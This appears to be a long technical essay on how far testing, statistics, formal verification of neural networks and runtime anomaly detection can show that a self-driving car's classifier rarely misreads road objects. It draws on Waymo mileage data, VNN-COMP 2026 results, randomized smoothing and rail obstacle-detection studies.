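Suppose a fleet has logged a million separate road objects, and 200 kinds of object appear exactly once. The probability that the next object is of a new kind is then about 200 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 5,000. If one object is removed from the log, the rest will contain another of its kind unless the removed object is one of those 200. The last object logged was as likely as any other to be one of the 200, so the chance that it was new when it arrived was about 1 in 5,000. One more observation hardly changes that chance, so it is about the same for the next object.

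This is useful because it estimates how often unseen kinds of object will appear. If a car passes 100 objects an hour, it encounters a new kind about every 50 hours. Even if only one in a thousand of these encounters led to an uncorrected confusion, there would be one hazard every 50,000 hours, which is 2,000 times the rate the target allows.

The estimate doesn't determine how many kinds are missing. The same figure could come from one unseen kind with a probability of 1 in 5,000 or from ten thousand kinds that are each far rarer. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. A log that separates red vans from blue vans has more kinds that occur only once, and if every image counts as its own kind, the estimated probability of something new is 100%. Objects of a familiar kind can also cause confusions, as when AlexNet missed upright cars in the middle of the road.

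### When the premises fail

The calculations so far assume that the sample consists of independent draws from the driving the car will do, but test fleets don't produce such a sample. Companies choose the cities and send the cars out when staff are available, and the cars pass the same junctions thousands of times. If none of those junctions has an overturned lorry, another thousand passes won't show how the classifier handles one.

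A measured miss rate also applies only while road conditions stay the same. Suppose a classifier always fails in a condition that makes up 1 in 100,000 encounters, and a test has correctly measured its miss rate as 1 in 100,000. In a region where the condition is a hundred times as common, the same classifier has a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. Real differences between places are large. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.10 crashes with at least a serious injury per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so a figure that pools the two cities changes whenever the company moves cars from one to the other.

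Wrong labels matter more as the claimed error rate falls. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, a test with 300,000 encounters contains 300 wrong labels, while a classifier at the limit of 1 in 100,000 would make only three misses. Staff can recheck each apparent failure by hand, but this won't catch cases where the labeller and the classifier both overlook the same dark car, because the test records those as correct. Such shared mistakes are most likely with objects that are hard to see.

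Lastly, the evidence applies to only one version of the software. Retraining after a failure produces a different network, for which the evidence strictly starts again from zero. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, and its total three months later was 271.3 million, so the fleet drives about 17 million miles a month. If Waymo replaced its software monthly and no one died, it could show at best that each version's death rate was below 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the 2013 human rate.

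Discarding all the earlier miles after a small update would be unreasonable, but counting them requires an argument, based on something other than those miles, that the update made nothing worse. Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. If a company tests 20 versions that are all exactly at the permitted limit, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

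### Ultra-high reliability

Aviation engineers had this argument about ordinary software decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered programs that must fail no more than about once in 10 million to a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets the stricter limit takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

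They then asked whether redundancy could reduce the amount of testing needed. If two separately written programs each fail in 1 run in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together in 1 run in 100 million. Testing each program is easy, but confirming that their failures are independent means checking the joint failure rate, which takes 300 million runs, as many as a single program with that failure rate would need. It isn't safe to assume independence either. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 programs written separately to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

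Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a person should believe after watching a program run for t hours without a failure. If that person began with no view about the failure rate, so that all rates seemed equally plausible, the probability of a further s hours without failure is

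t / (t + s)

After t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is one half. After a year without a failure, the chance of getting through 100 million more hours is about 1 in 11,000. Someone who starts out confident in the program will reach a higher figure, but they will believe in a rate of one failure per billion hours after a feasible test only if they believed something close to it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that careful development and experience with similar systems count as evidence, but they saw no sound way to turn that evidence into such an extreme number.

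These arguments apply at least as strongly to a classifier, because its developers understand much less about why it works than programmers do about their own code. But a classifier in a car with other sensors doesn't have to meet the whole target alone. Attempts to use less data rely either on sharing the target with other sensors or on choosing the test images more cleverly.

### Sampling where the failures are

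Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a failure happens once in a million ordinary samples, and the tester changes the sampling so that it happens once in ten. Each failure then counts, on average, as 1/100,000 of a failure. In general, the tester draws each input x from a chosen distribution q instead of the true distribution f, and gives each failure the weight f(x)/q(x). The sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples estimates the true failure rate.

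In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues tried this on MicronNet, a small convolutional network that classifies German traffic signs with 98.7% accuracy. They took one correctly classified 32-by-32-pixel picture from each class and added random noise to every pixel to estimate how often the noise changes the network's answer.

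To locate the failures, they first used 40,000 pictures to train a simpler network to predict which pictures MicronNet gets wrong. Then they searched this substitute for the most probable failures, meaning the smallest amounts of noise that produce an error. The search relies on the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks and took 72 hours to find 100 such points. Finally, they drew new noisy pictures from around those points, ran MicronNet on them, and weighted the errors.

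With the weaker of two noise levels, the results were:

| Method | Estimated error rate | Samples for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 2.0 in a million | 18,181,798 |
| Deep importance sampling | 2.04 in a million | 418,983 |
| Earlier method that gives an upper bound | 28.8 in a million | 118,370 |

The new method needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling and gave almost the same estimate. The saving may be larger, because the usual formula suggests that plain sampling would need about 50 million samples at this error rate. With stronger noise and an error rate near 1 in 1,200, the new method only halved the number of samples, and its estimate was 9% too low.

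Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the substitute network misses a whole region of failures, the sampler may never sample that region, and the estimate will look precise but be too low. The 100 points were a small fraction of those that exist. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their method's correctness guarantee is much weaker than that of the upper-bound method, which overstated the risk fourteenfold.

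A larger obstacle to using this method for rare confusions is that the weights require the true probability of every input. The team knew it because they had generated the noise from a formula. Nobody has a formula for how often a car on the road lies on its side in the rain, and a wrong guess changes the estimated risk in proportion. The method makes it easier to calculate a failure rate under a known distribution, but most of the difficulty on the road is that the distribution is unknown.

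### The Bremen estimate for trains

Jan Peleska and colleagues at the University of Bremen instead asked how bad a single classifier is allowed to be. They considered a driverless freight train with a top speed of 120 km/h that has to detect obstacles on the track by camera. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) sets the limit at one missed obstacle per 10 million hours.

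They assumed that a single channel, meaning a camera with its own recognition software, misses 4% of obstacles. Two channels form a module, which reports an obstacle if either of them does, so a module misses 0.04² = 0.0016 of obstacles. Three modules watch the track together, and the train brakes unless all three agree that it is clear. With an obstacle or a degraded image twice a day, the hourly rate of missed obstacles is

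(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about 1/300 of the limit. By the same formula, a single module would come to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than a thousand times the limit. The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the single module.

Each channel needs only a modest test because the design doesn't require it to be very reliable. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated that about 370,000 labelled images would measure an error rate near 4% to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. They thought this simple test would be hard to defend because nobody could show that the images were representative. So they proposed a second test, which divides the images into classes by how the network processes them and requires every batch of test images to include at least one from each class.

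The calculation is the same as for collecting a full set of picture cards from random packets, where the last few cards take the longest to find. For 332 classes, a batch would need about 53,000 images on average. To be safe, the team used five batches of 90,000, or 450,000 images in all. No public set of railway obstacles existed, so the team invented the inputs to this calculation: ten types of obstacle, at most two on the track at once, and a 2% error rate.

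Peleska and colleagues also estimated how common a class could be and still be missed entirely by the test. In simulations, a class that made up 1 in 10,000 images appeared in every batch, while one that made up 1 in 100,000 was missing from one of the five batches. They took 1 in 100,000 as the limit for an undiscovered class. The rule of three supports this, because 450,000 independent images with nothing new would exclude such a class at about 99% confidence. But like the Good–Turing estimate, this limit applies only to the mix of images that the testers drew from.

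The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the six channels miss obstacles independently, which lets it raise 0.04 to the sixth power. If one obstacle in a thousand is so strange that all six channels miss it, the hourly rate is 8 × 10⁻⁵, or about 800 times the limit, however good the channels are otherwise. To stay within the limit, such shared misses must be rarer than about 1 in 830,000 obstacles. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, because confirming that rate by testing would take 2.5 million obstacles without a shared miss.

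Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing whether channels are independent by comparing the pixels each one relied on. But two channels can rely on different pixels and still fail on the same obstacle. For example, AlexNet and Inception-v3 differ in design, but both tend to misclassify objects in unusual poses, so their errors are dependent. Pairing each neural network with a conventional program may help, since the program wasn't trained on the same images, but fog or darkness would affect both.

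### Safer than perception

Fränzle and Hein, in *Safer Than Perception*, expect acceptable accident rates to remain orders of magnitude below the misperception rates that anyone can achieve or guarantee, and they argue that better measurement of classifiers won't close this gap. People drive well over a million kilometres between accidents that injure someone, and the public expects automated cars to do better. In poor visibility, the share of objects that a system detects can fall below two thirds, and the share it classifies correctly below 90%. Fränzle and Hein also point out that achieving an extremely low error rate and proving it are separate problems, both very hard.

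The Bremen calculation is compatible with this view, since it starts from a 4% miss rate. Fränzle and Hein would rather change the car's decision rule. In their example, the road ahead is divided into cells, and the car considers pulling out if it detects any kind of obstacle in any of ten cells. It can fail to detect anything in most of the cells, or mistake a rubbish bin for a tyre, and still decide correctly. If it missed each cell independently one time in three, it would miss all ten about once in 59,000 times.

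The check on oncoming traffic is harder because the car may pull out only if every cell in the other lane is free, so one undetected motorcycle can make the decision wrong. Fränzle and Hein propose automatically rewriting such conditions to tolerate single errors, and consider gains of several orders of magnitude plausible. This seems a better use of effort than trying to certify a classifier at one error in a trillion images. But the gain again depends on errors not occurring together, and an object that looks unusual in one of the ten cells is likely to look unusual in the others.

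### What robotaxi mileage demonstrates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, which looked out of reach in 2016. Waymo's total is about 200 times what Google's test cars had driven by 2015. It drove those miles largely as a commercial service, which fits RAND's prediction that the evidence would come after the cars were on the road.

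Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small count, compatible with a true average of up to nine, but even nine would be 85% fewer than 58. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82%, based on far more crashes.

Waymo's cars had no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag went off, while human drivers would have had about 54 over the same distance. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the rate for Waymo's cars is below 1.1 per 100 million miles, compared with about 20 for people. Driving into a fixed object that the system failed to recognise would often be a crash of this type, so this is evidence that such confusions seldom cause crashes severe enough to set off an airbag.

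*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (a US research body funded by insurers), covers about 50 million driverless miles. It finds that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. TechSpot gives the rates of police-reportable crashes as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, from data for 2021 to 2024. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

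The evidence on deaths alone is still limited. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets. Waymo's comparison leaves freeways out of the human figures, covers cities with hardly any snow, and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

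All of these figures describe a whole vehicle, with lidar, radar, maps and remote staff. The crash rate can be low even if the classifier makes many mistakes, as long as the rest of the system catches them. Other people's driving also affects the count. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* draws on 78 reports of serious crashes, including one in which an SUV tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. Injury counts also leave out confusions that hurt nobody, such as any that contributed to Waymo's closed-lane incidents.

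At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's mileage comes to about 11 million hours. Demonstrating the illustrative target of one hazard per 100 million hours would take 300 million hours of driving, all with the same software.

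## What mathematical proofs about a classifier cover

Given a network's weights and an exact description of a set of images, a program can sometimes prove, without any test driving, that the network classifies every image in the set correctly, including images that no camera has recorded. The usefulness of such a proof for road safety depends on which sets people can describe and programs can analyze.

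### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same class c to every image in a perturbation set around an image x₀. If each colour value may change by at most ε, and z_c(x) is the network's score for class c on image x, the property is

z_c(x) > z_k(x) for every other class k and every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

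Researchers often write ε as a fraction of the brightness range, so 2/255 means two brightness steps.

If a person supplies c by looking at x₀ and saying "car", the proof rules out a confusion for every image in the set. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) instead states the goal as giving every altered image the same prediction as the original. A network that labels an overturned bus "bridge", and keeps doing so under every small change, meets that condition and is locally robust around that picture, even though its label is wrong.

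### How a proof works

Take a toy network with a single input x, the brightness of one pixel. Let f(x) be its score for "car" minus the score for the strongest rival, so that the network answers "car" whenever f is positive. Suppose

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.05

and x can be anything from 0 to 0.3. Trying a million values of x would still leave gaps between them. Bound propagation pushes the whole range through the network at once.

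The simplest version keeps only the lowest and highest possible values at each step. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 0.3. The second input, x − 0.1, lies between −0.1 and 0.2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2. The lowest possible value of f is therefore 0 − 0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15. This bound is correct, but the proof fails because the bound is negative.

The network never actually reaches −0.15. To get there, x would have to be 0 in the first ReLU and 0.3 in the second. Interval arithmetic loses the fact that both contain the same x. A better method keeps x as a symbol and splits the range at 0.1, where the second ReLU switches on:

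- From 0 to 0.1, the second ReLU outputs zero, so f(x) = x + 0.05, which is at least 0.05.
- From 0.1 to 0.3, f(x) = x − (x − 0.1) + 0.05 = 0.15.

So f is at least 0.05 everywhere, and the network outputs "car" over the whole range. Splitting alone would not have proved this, because plain intervals on the second piece still give a lower bound of 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.05 = −0.05.

Practical tools also use a method that takes less computation. Over this range, ReLU(x − 0.1) never rises above the straight line joining its two end points, 2x/3. Therefore f(x) ≥ x − 2x/3 + 0.05 = x/3 + 0.05, which is at least 0.05, and no split is necessary. In a deep network, every such line adds some slack, which accumulates from layer to layer. The tools therefore alternate between the two methods. They compute a bound with straight lines, and if it is negative, they pick one ReLU, treat "on" and "off" as separate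 cases, and compute a bound for each.

The number of cases can double with every split. AlexNet's first layer alone has 290,400 outputs, so in the worst case the search would not finish in any practical time. But when ε is tiny, most ReLUs stay on or stay off for every image in the set and don't need splitting. This is why proofs about large networks tend to cover only very small changes to an image.

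### What the tools proved in 2026

Developers of these tools have competed every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for each wrong answer, and got nothing if it ran out of time.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) quotes α,β-CROWN's developers on an improvement from that year that more than halved the running time on one set of control problems. Vibecheck came second in 2026, settling 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in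 two months by having an AI coding agent write it.

Many of the problems have nothing to do with cameras. Four sets come closest to recognising things on the road:

| Network and allowed change | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, from one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, 1 brightness step | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Traffic signs, 3 steps | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
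| Traffic signs, 5, 10 or 15 steps | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Reduced YOLO detector, size of change not stated | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Camera motion, around 0.00001 m or 0.00025 degrees | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |

VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, has 138 million weights, more than twice as many as AlexNet. It takes images of the same size and consists of convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and fully connected layers. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties in less than half a minute each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. AlexNet's size is therefore no longer an obstacle in itself. AlexNet also has a step that rescales the outputs of neighbouring filters, which a tool would have to bound separately because it isn't piecewise linear. However, each proof covers only one photograph, and Ladner and colleagues don't give ε for any of the 18.

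The three traffic-sign networks are binarized and come from Postovan and Erașcu. Two of them recognise more than 95% of German signs. The competition tested each network on three photographs at five values of ε. The results identify problems by number, not by ε, so the table's split by size assumes that the five problems for each photograph run from the smallest ε to the largest, which fits the pattern of the answers. No tool produced a robustness proof for these networks. For every photograph, α,β-CROWN found a misclassified version within five brightness steps, a change that a person would barely notice. Only three of the thirteen tools settled any of these problems, although binarization was supposed to make proofs easier.

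The YOLO result is the most relevant to missed cars because it concerns detection. The property holds if at least one box still reports the object with enough confidence after any allowed change, but the organisers' description doesn't specify how closely that box must fit the object. The network is also a much reduced version of YOLOv2 that takes 52-by-52-pixel images, in which the stopped car at 40 m would be about two pixels wide.

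### Wrong proofs

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum gave 58, and the winning tool gave one.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is harder to catch, because another tool has to find a counterexample. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, a newer kind of network, in roughly one second each. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The people who set these problems had removed those with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose tools that report false proofs. In another problem set, eight properties were false, and ACT lost points on seven of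 them. ACT received full marks on the vision transformer problems, but its 200 proofs may be a real advance or the result of a bug.

The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check. This seems close to essential for a safety case, because otherwise an assessor has to trust the verifier as well as the classifier.

Rounding is a further problem because many tools analyze a classifier as if it computed with exact real numbers. The chip in a car rounds every result, and different chips and software libraries round differently. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding alone can move an image very close to the boundary between two classes to the other side. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say that their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A car maker would need a tool that accounts for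 rounding on the processor in the car.

### Training for provability

Proofs become easier if developers train the network with the proof in mind, by rewarding it for good bounds as well as for correct labels. One of the new problem sets in 2026 uses networks trained in this way, which its proposer describes as state of the art. These are the results for the standard-width networks:

| Test images | ε | Correct | Correct and proved robust |
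|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 pixels, 10 classes) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (64 pixels, 200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Training for this kind of robustness greatly reduces accuracy. The network trained to withstand eight brightness steps classifies only 57% of unaltered photographs correctly, in a ten-class problem on which ordinary networks score well over 90%. That is too inaccurate for a car, especially when the protection covers only changes that people can hardly see. The proofs are also slow. In preparing this set, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems, and 2,994 of them were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds.

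### Randomized smoothing

Another method never looks inside the network, so the network's size and type don't matter. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for every colour value, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. Suppose the winning class has probability at least pA and every other class at most pB. Then the answer stays the same for every image within a distance of

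R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and distance means the square root of the sum of all squared changes.

The formula comes from the worst case when an attacker shifts the image by a distance d. Among all classifiers that give the winning class probability pA before the shift, that probability drops most for one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, where it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). The runner-up's probability can likewise rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). These two bounds are equal when d = R, so no smaller shift can change the winner.

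With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the change is spread evenly over all of them, each can move by

1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0030

which is about three quarters of one brightness step. If the change affects only the patch of roughly nine by seven pixels that a car at 40 m occupies, each value can move by about 22 steps. The radius isn't enough to turn a single black pixel white, since changing its three values from 0 to 1 is a distance of 1.73.

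Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the formula in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) and showed that no larger radius can be proved from pA and pB alone. On ImageNet, their smoothed network classified 49% of the test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. They estimated pA by running 100,000 noisy copies of each image, so each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty. At the 2,800 images per second that NVIDIA reported for AlexNet on the DRIVE PX 2, one such certificate would take about 36 seconds.

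A network trained on clean photographs usually fails on images this noisy. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues solved this by removing the noise with a ready-made image generator before passing the image to an existing classifier, and they reached 71% at the same radius. An AlexNet-era classifier could be certified in the same way, but the certificate would apply to the generator, classifier and voting together. In 2025, Lei and colleagues reported a further average gain of about five percentage points over such methods, with larger gains at larger radii.

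The main weakness of these proofs is that they cover only very small changes to an image. At a radius of 0.5, a change spread evenly across the image shifts each pixel value by a third of a brightness step. Even a score of 100% would not cover the same car seen from two metres further left.

### Rotation, haze and a moving camera

Some certificates cover a physical change with only one or two parameters, instead of small changes to every pixel. The changed images can then differ greatly from the original.

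Haze is an easy case. Paterson, Wu and colleagues, in *DeepCert* (2021), model it by mixing the image with a single fog colour w:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·w

As t goes from 0 to 0.5, a black pixel in white haze changes by more than 120 brightness steps, far more than any ε in the competition. Because only t varies, the images form a straight line, and along it a ReLU network's scores form straight segments that a program can check one by one. The set contains only the images on this line, so it excludes haze that gets denser with distance, as real fog does. In real fog, a car 40 m away is fainter than the road just in front of the bonnet.

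Rotation is harder because a computer has to calculate new pixel values between the old ones. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) rotates the image by many closely spaced angles, calculates how much it can change between neighbouring angles, and uses randomized smoothing to cover the gaps. This method certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images against any rotation of up to 30 degrees. The guarantee applies to rotation of the flat picture, as if someone had tilted the camera. It can't cover a car that has turned on the road, because the turned car shows a side missing from the original photograph.

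To cover new viewpoints, a program needs a model of the scene. For the camera-motion problems in the 2026 competition, researchers built such models by scanning indoor scenes as dense clouds of points. They then calculated what a camera would see as it moved slightly along one axis or turned about another. For each pixel, they took the lowest and highest value over the whole movement, and the tools had to prove that the class stayed the same for any combination of values in those ranges. The ranges cover all the real views but also combinations that no camera position would produce, so some of the six counterexamples may be impossible views.

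The movements are tiny. A car at 20 m/s travels a hundredth of a millimetre in half a millionth of a second. But small proofs can be combined to cover a larger range, and each took α,β-CROWN only about 0.6 seconds. In the stopped-car example, the system has to report the obstacle somewhere between 40 m and 25 m. If proofs about a road scene could cover movements of the same size, those 15 m would take 750,000 proofs, or about five days on one machine, which is practical. Letting the stopped car's sideways position also vary by one metre would multiply the number of proofs by 50,000 and increase the time to about 700 years. Varying its angle, colour, shape or lighting would multiply both again. These estimates assume that every proof succeeds, while in the competition 6 in 100 failed. The result would apply only to the scanned car on the scanned road.

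### Specifications from a second network

Nobody has a formula for most of the changes that matter on the road, such as a different model of car, but researchers can produce them with a generative model, a second network that turns a few numbers into a picture. Connecting it to the classifier gives one large network that takes those numbers as input. A verifier can then try to prove that the classifier is right for every picture the model generates from a given range of those numbers.

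Three problem sets in the 2026 competition work like this:

| Generated pictures | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle at a chosen distance ahead | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits, slanted sideways | 72 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| A taxiway seen from an aircraft | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |

The vehicle problems are the closest to driving. The generator takes a distance and four other numbers that control the surroundings, and produces the image a camera would see, at a resolution of 32 or 64 pixels. Another network uses the image to estimate the distance. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator for all inputs in a small range.

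The "correct answer" is only the distance that someone typed into the generator, and in 12 of the 21 problems the estimator's answer didn't always match it. These counterexamples don't show which network was wrong, because the estimator may have misjudged a good picture or the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance. The eight proofs are ambiguous too, because two networks that were wrong in the same way would also agree.

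These problems also show why a proof is better than a dense sample. SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and searches near the extreme outputs, reports a property as true if it finds no violation. It found 10 of the 12 violations in the vehicle problems and apparently reported the other two properties as true, which lost it 300 points. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (Hanspal, 2023) makes a similar case for proofs, since even a small range of inputs to a generator contains infinitely many pictures.

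Hanspal also concedes the main objection, that nothing guarantees the generator can produce everything it should. In Hanspal's view, the method is most useful for changes that are hard to define mathematically. That seems fair, but for those changes nobody can check the generator against a definition.

### Objects that nobody supplied

Every certificate for photographs starts from an image whose correct label a person knows, so no certificate covers an overturned bus unless someone has supplied a picture of one. There are several possible replies to this apparently decisive objection to using proofs against rare confusions.

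Proofs can cover far more than the surroundings of a single example. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has been a standard problem since 2017. Its specifications cover whole regions of flight situations, and the best tools settled all 186 problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each network has five inputs, all physical quantities that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, so an engineer can write "whenever the other aircraft is far away" as a range of numbers. Pixels have no such meaning, and no formula in terms of pixels defines a bus. For image classifiers, the obstacle is mostly writing the specification, and faster verifiers won't remove it.

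Another reply is to make the perturbation sets larger until they overlap. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle guided Numerical Optimization* (2023) describes a method that gives each input value its own range and widens the ranges as long as the network stays robust. The resulting sets were 5.1 times larger than those of earlier methods. On a data set with only two inputs, their average diameter was 93% of the best possible, compared with 26% for earlier methods.

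For photographs, however, larger sets of this kind soon become wrong. Take the stopped car that fills nine by seven pixels and suppose that it differs from the road behind it by 50 brightness steps. Erasing the car from the picture is a change of distance

(50/255) × √(9 × 7 × 3) ≈ 2.7

Moving the same car two metres to the side means erasing it in one place and drawing it in another, a distance of about 3.8, so the empty road is closer to the original picture than the moved car is. Any ball around the original that is large enough to include the moved car also includes the empty road, and a network that was robust over the whole ball would report a car on the empty road. Limiting the change in each pixel to ε doesn't help, because both pictures enter the set when ε reaches 50 steps. Widening the range separately for each pixel doesn't help either, because ranges that allow the car to move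 also allow it to disappear.

Geng and colleagues found that the regions tools could verify around known examples were too small to contain new test images. They suggest describing a class by the pattern of neurons that its examples activate, which gives much larger regions. But an overturned bus that doesn't activate the "bus" pattern falls outside the region, and the network is likely to be wrong in exactly that case.

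The most promising reply relies on generators. Changing a generator's inputs can move the car in the picture without producing an empty road along the way, so a set of its pictures can be wide and still have a single correct label. To use such a proof as evidence about real roads, a developer must trust that the generator draws a car whenever its inputs call for one, that the range of inputs includes the situations the classifier will meet, and, above all, that every real picture of a car is very close to some picture the generator can draw. Generators learn from recordings and have gaps too, as M4World showed with rare objects. A generator with four numbers for the surroundings cannot draw an overturned bus if its training pictures showed only upright vehicles.

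Testers could measure how complete a generator is by collecting real pictures of stopped cars and searching for a generator input that reproduces each one to within ε. If the classifier is provably right for everything within ε of a generated picture, it can only miss cars that the generator fails to reproduce. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that such cars are fewer than 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 stopped cars without a failure. Testing the classifier directly would require the same number, so the proof saves no data for a single classifier.

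The saving comes when the software is updated, because a direct test has to start again whenever the weights change, but the completeness of the generator doesn't depend on the classifier. As long as the camera, the roads and the generator stay the same, a developer could reuse the 300,000 cars and would only have to prove the property again for each new network. This would remove one of the worst problems with statistical evidence, but it would require a generator that reproduces full road scenes to within a few brightness steps and a verifier that can handle the generator's whole range of inputs. In 2026, the tools worked on small ranges of pictures no more than 64 pixels wide, and more than half of the vehicle problems ended in a counterexample.

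## Catching misread objects while the car is driving

A driving system can be safe even if its classifier makes mistakes, as long as something else in the car catches each dangerous one in time. In the stopped-car example, the car has 0.75 seconds, or 22 images, to do this. A second program can try to detect that an image is unfamiliar, or another sensor can detect something solid ahead without classifying it. Engineers can also design the controller to tolerate perception errors up to a certain size.

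### Scores and thresholds

An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training distribution did not contain. A detector for such inputs calculates a score for each image or each pixel, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the classifier's own probabilities:

S = 1 − max(p₁, …, p_K)

The sofa that the network called a car with 84% confidence scores 0.16, and a real car that the network recognises with 87% confidence scores 0.13. A threshold of 0.15 would separate the two, but it would also raise a false alarm for a car recognised with 82% confidence and miss a sofa called a car with 90% confidence. A lower threshold catches more novel objects but raises more false alarms.

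To compare detectors fairly, researchers set each threshold so that the detector flags 95% of the anomalous pixels. They then report what share of the normal pixels it also flags, a figure called FPR95. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, start from the score above and train an extra part of the network to refine the suspicious regions. Some of their training pictures show ordinary background objects that they had moved onto the road, because detectors trained only on exotic pasted-in objects tend to react to strange textures and overlook a familiar thing in the wrong place. Their results, next to those they list for another 2026 method, PixOOD, are:

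| Benchmark | Images | FPR95, LARAD | FPR95, PixOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIYC, varied anomalies | 100 | 2.51% | 54.33% |
| SMIYC, small obstacles | 327 | 0.07% | 0.30% |
| RoadAnomaly | 60 | 3.96% | 4.30% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 100 | 11.58% | 0.54% |

This is rapid progress, since a well-known method from 2022 flagged 40.8% of the normal pixels on the first benchmark. But PixOOD does very well on two collections and is nearly useless on another. LARAD is weakest on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where it flags about twenty times as many normal pixels as PixOOD. Mu and his co-authors attribute this to LARAD's reliance on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects. They also show it wrongly flagging a carriage and distant mountains, neither of which resembled anything in the training scenes.

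The image counts come from *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026). The paper follows the usual practice of counting an object as anomalous only if it belongs to none of the known classes, so these benchmarks don't measure whether a detector would notice an overturned bus, because buses are a known class.

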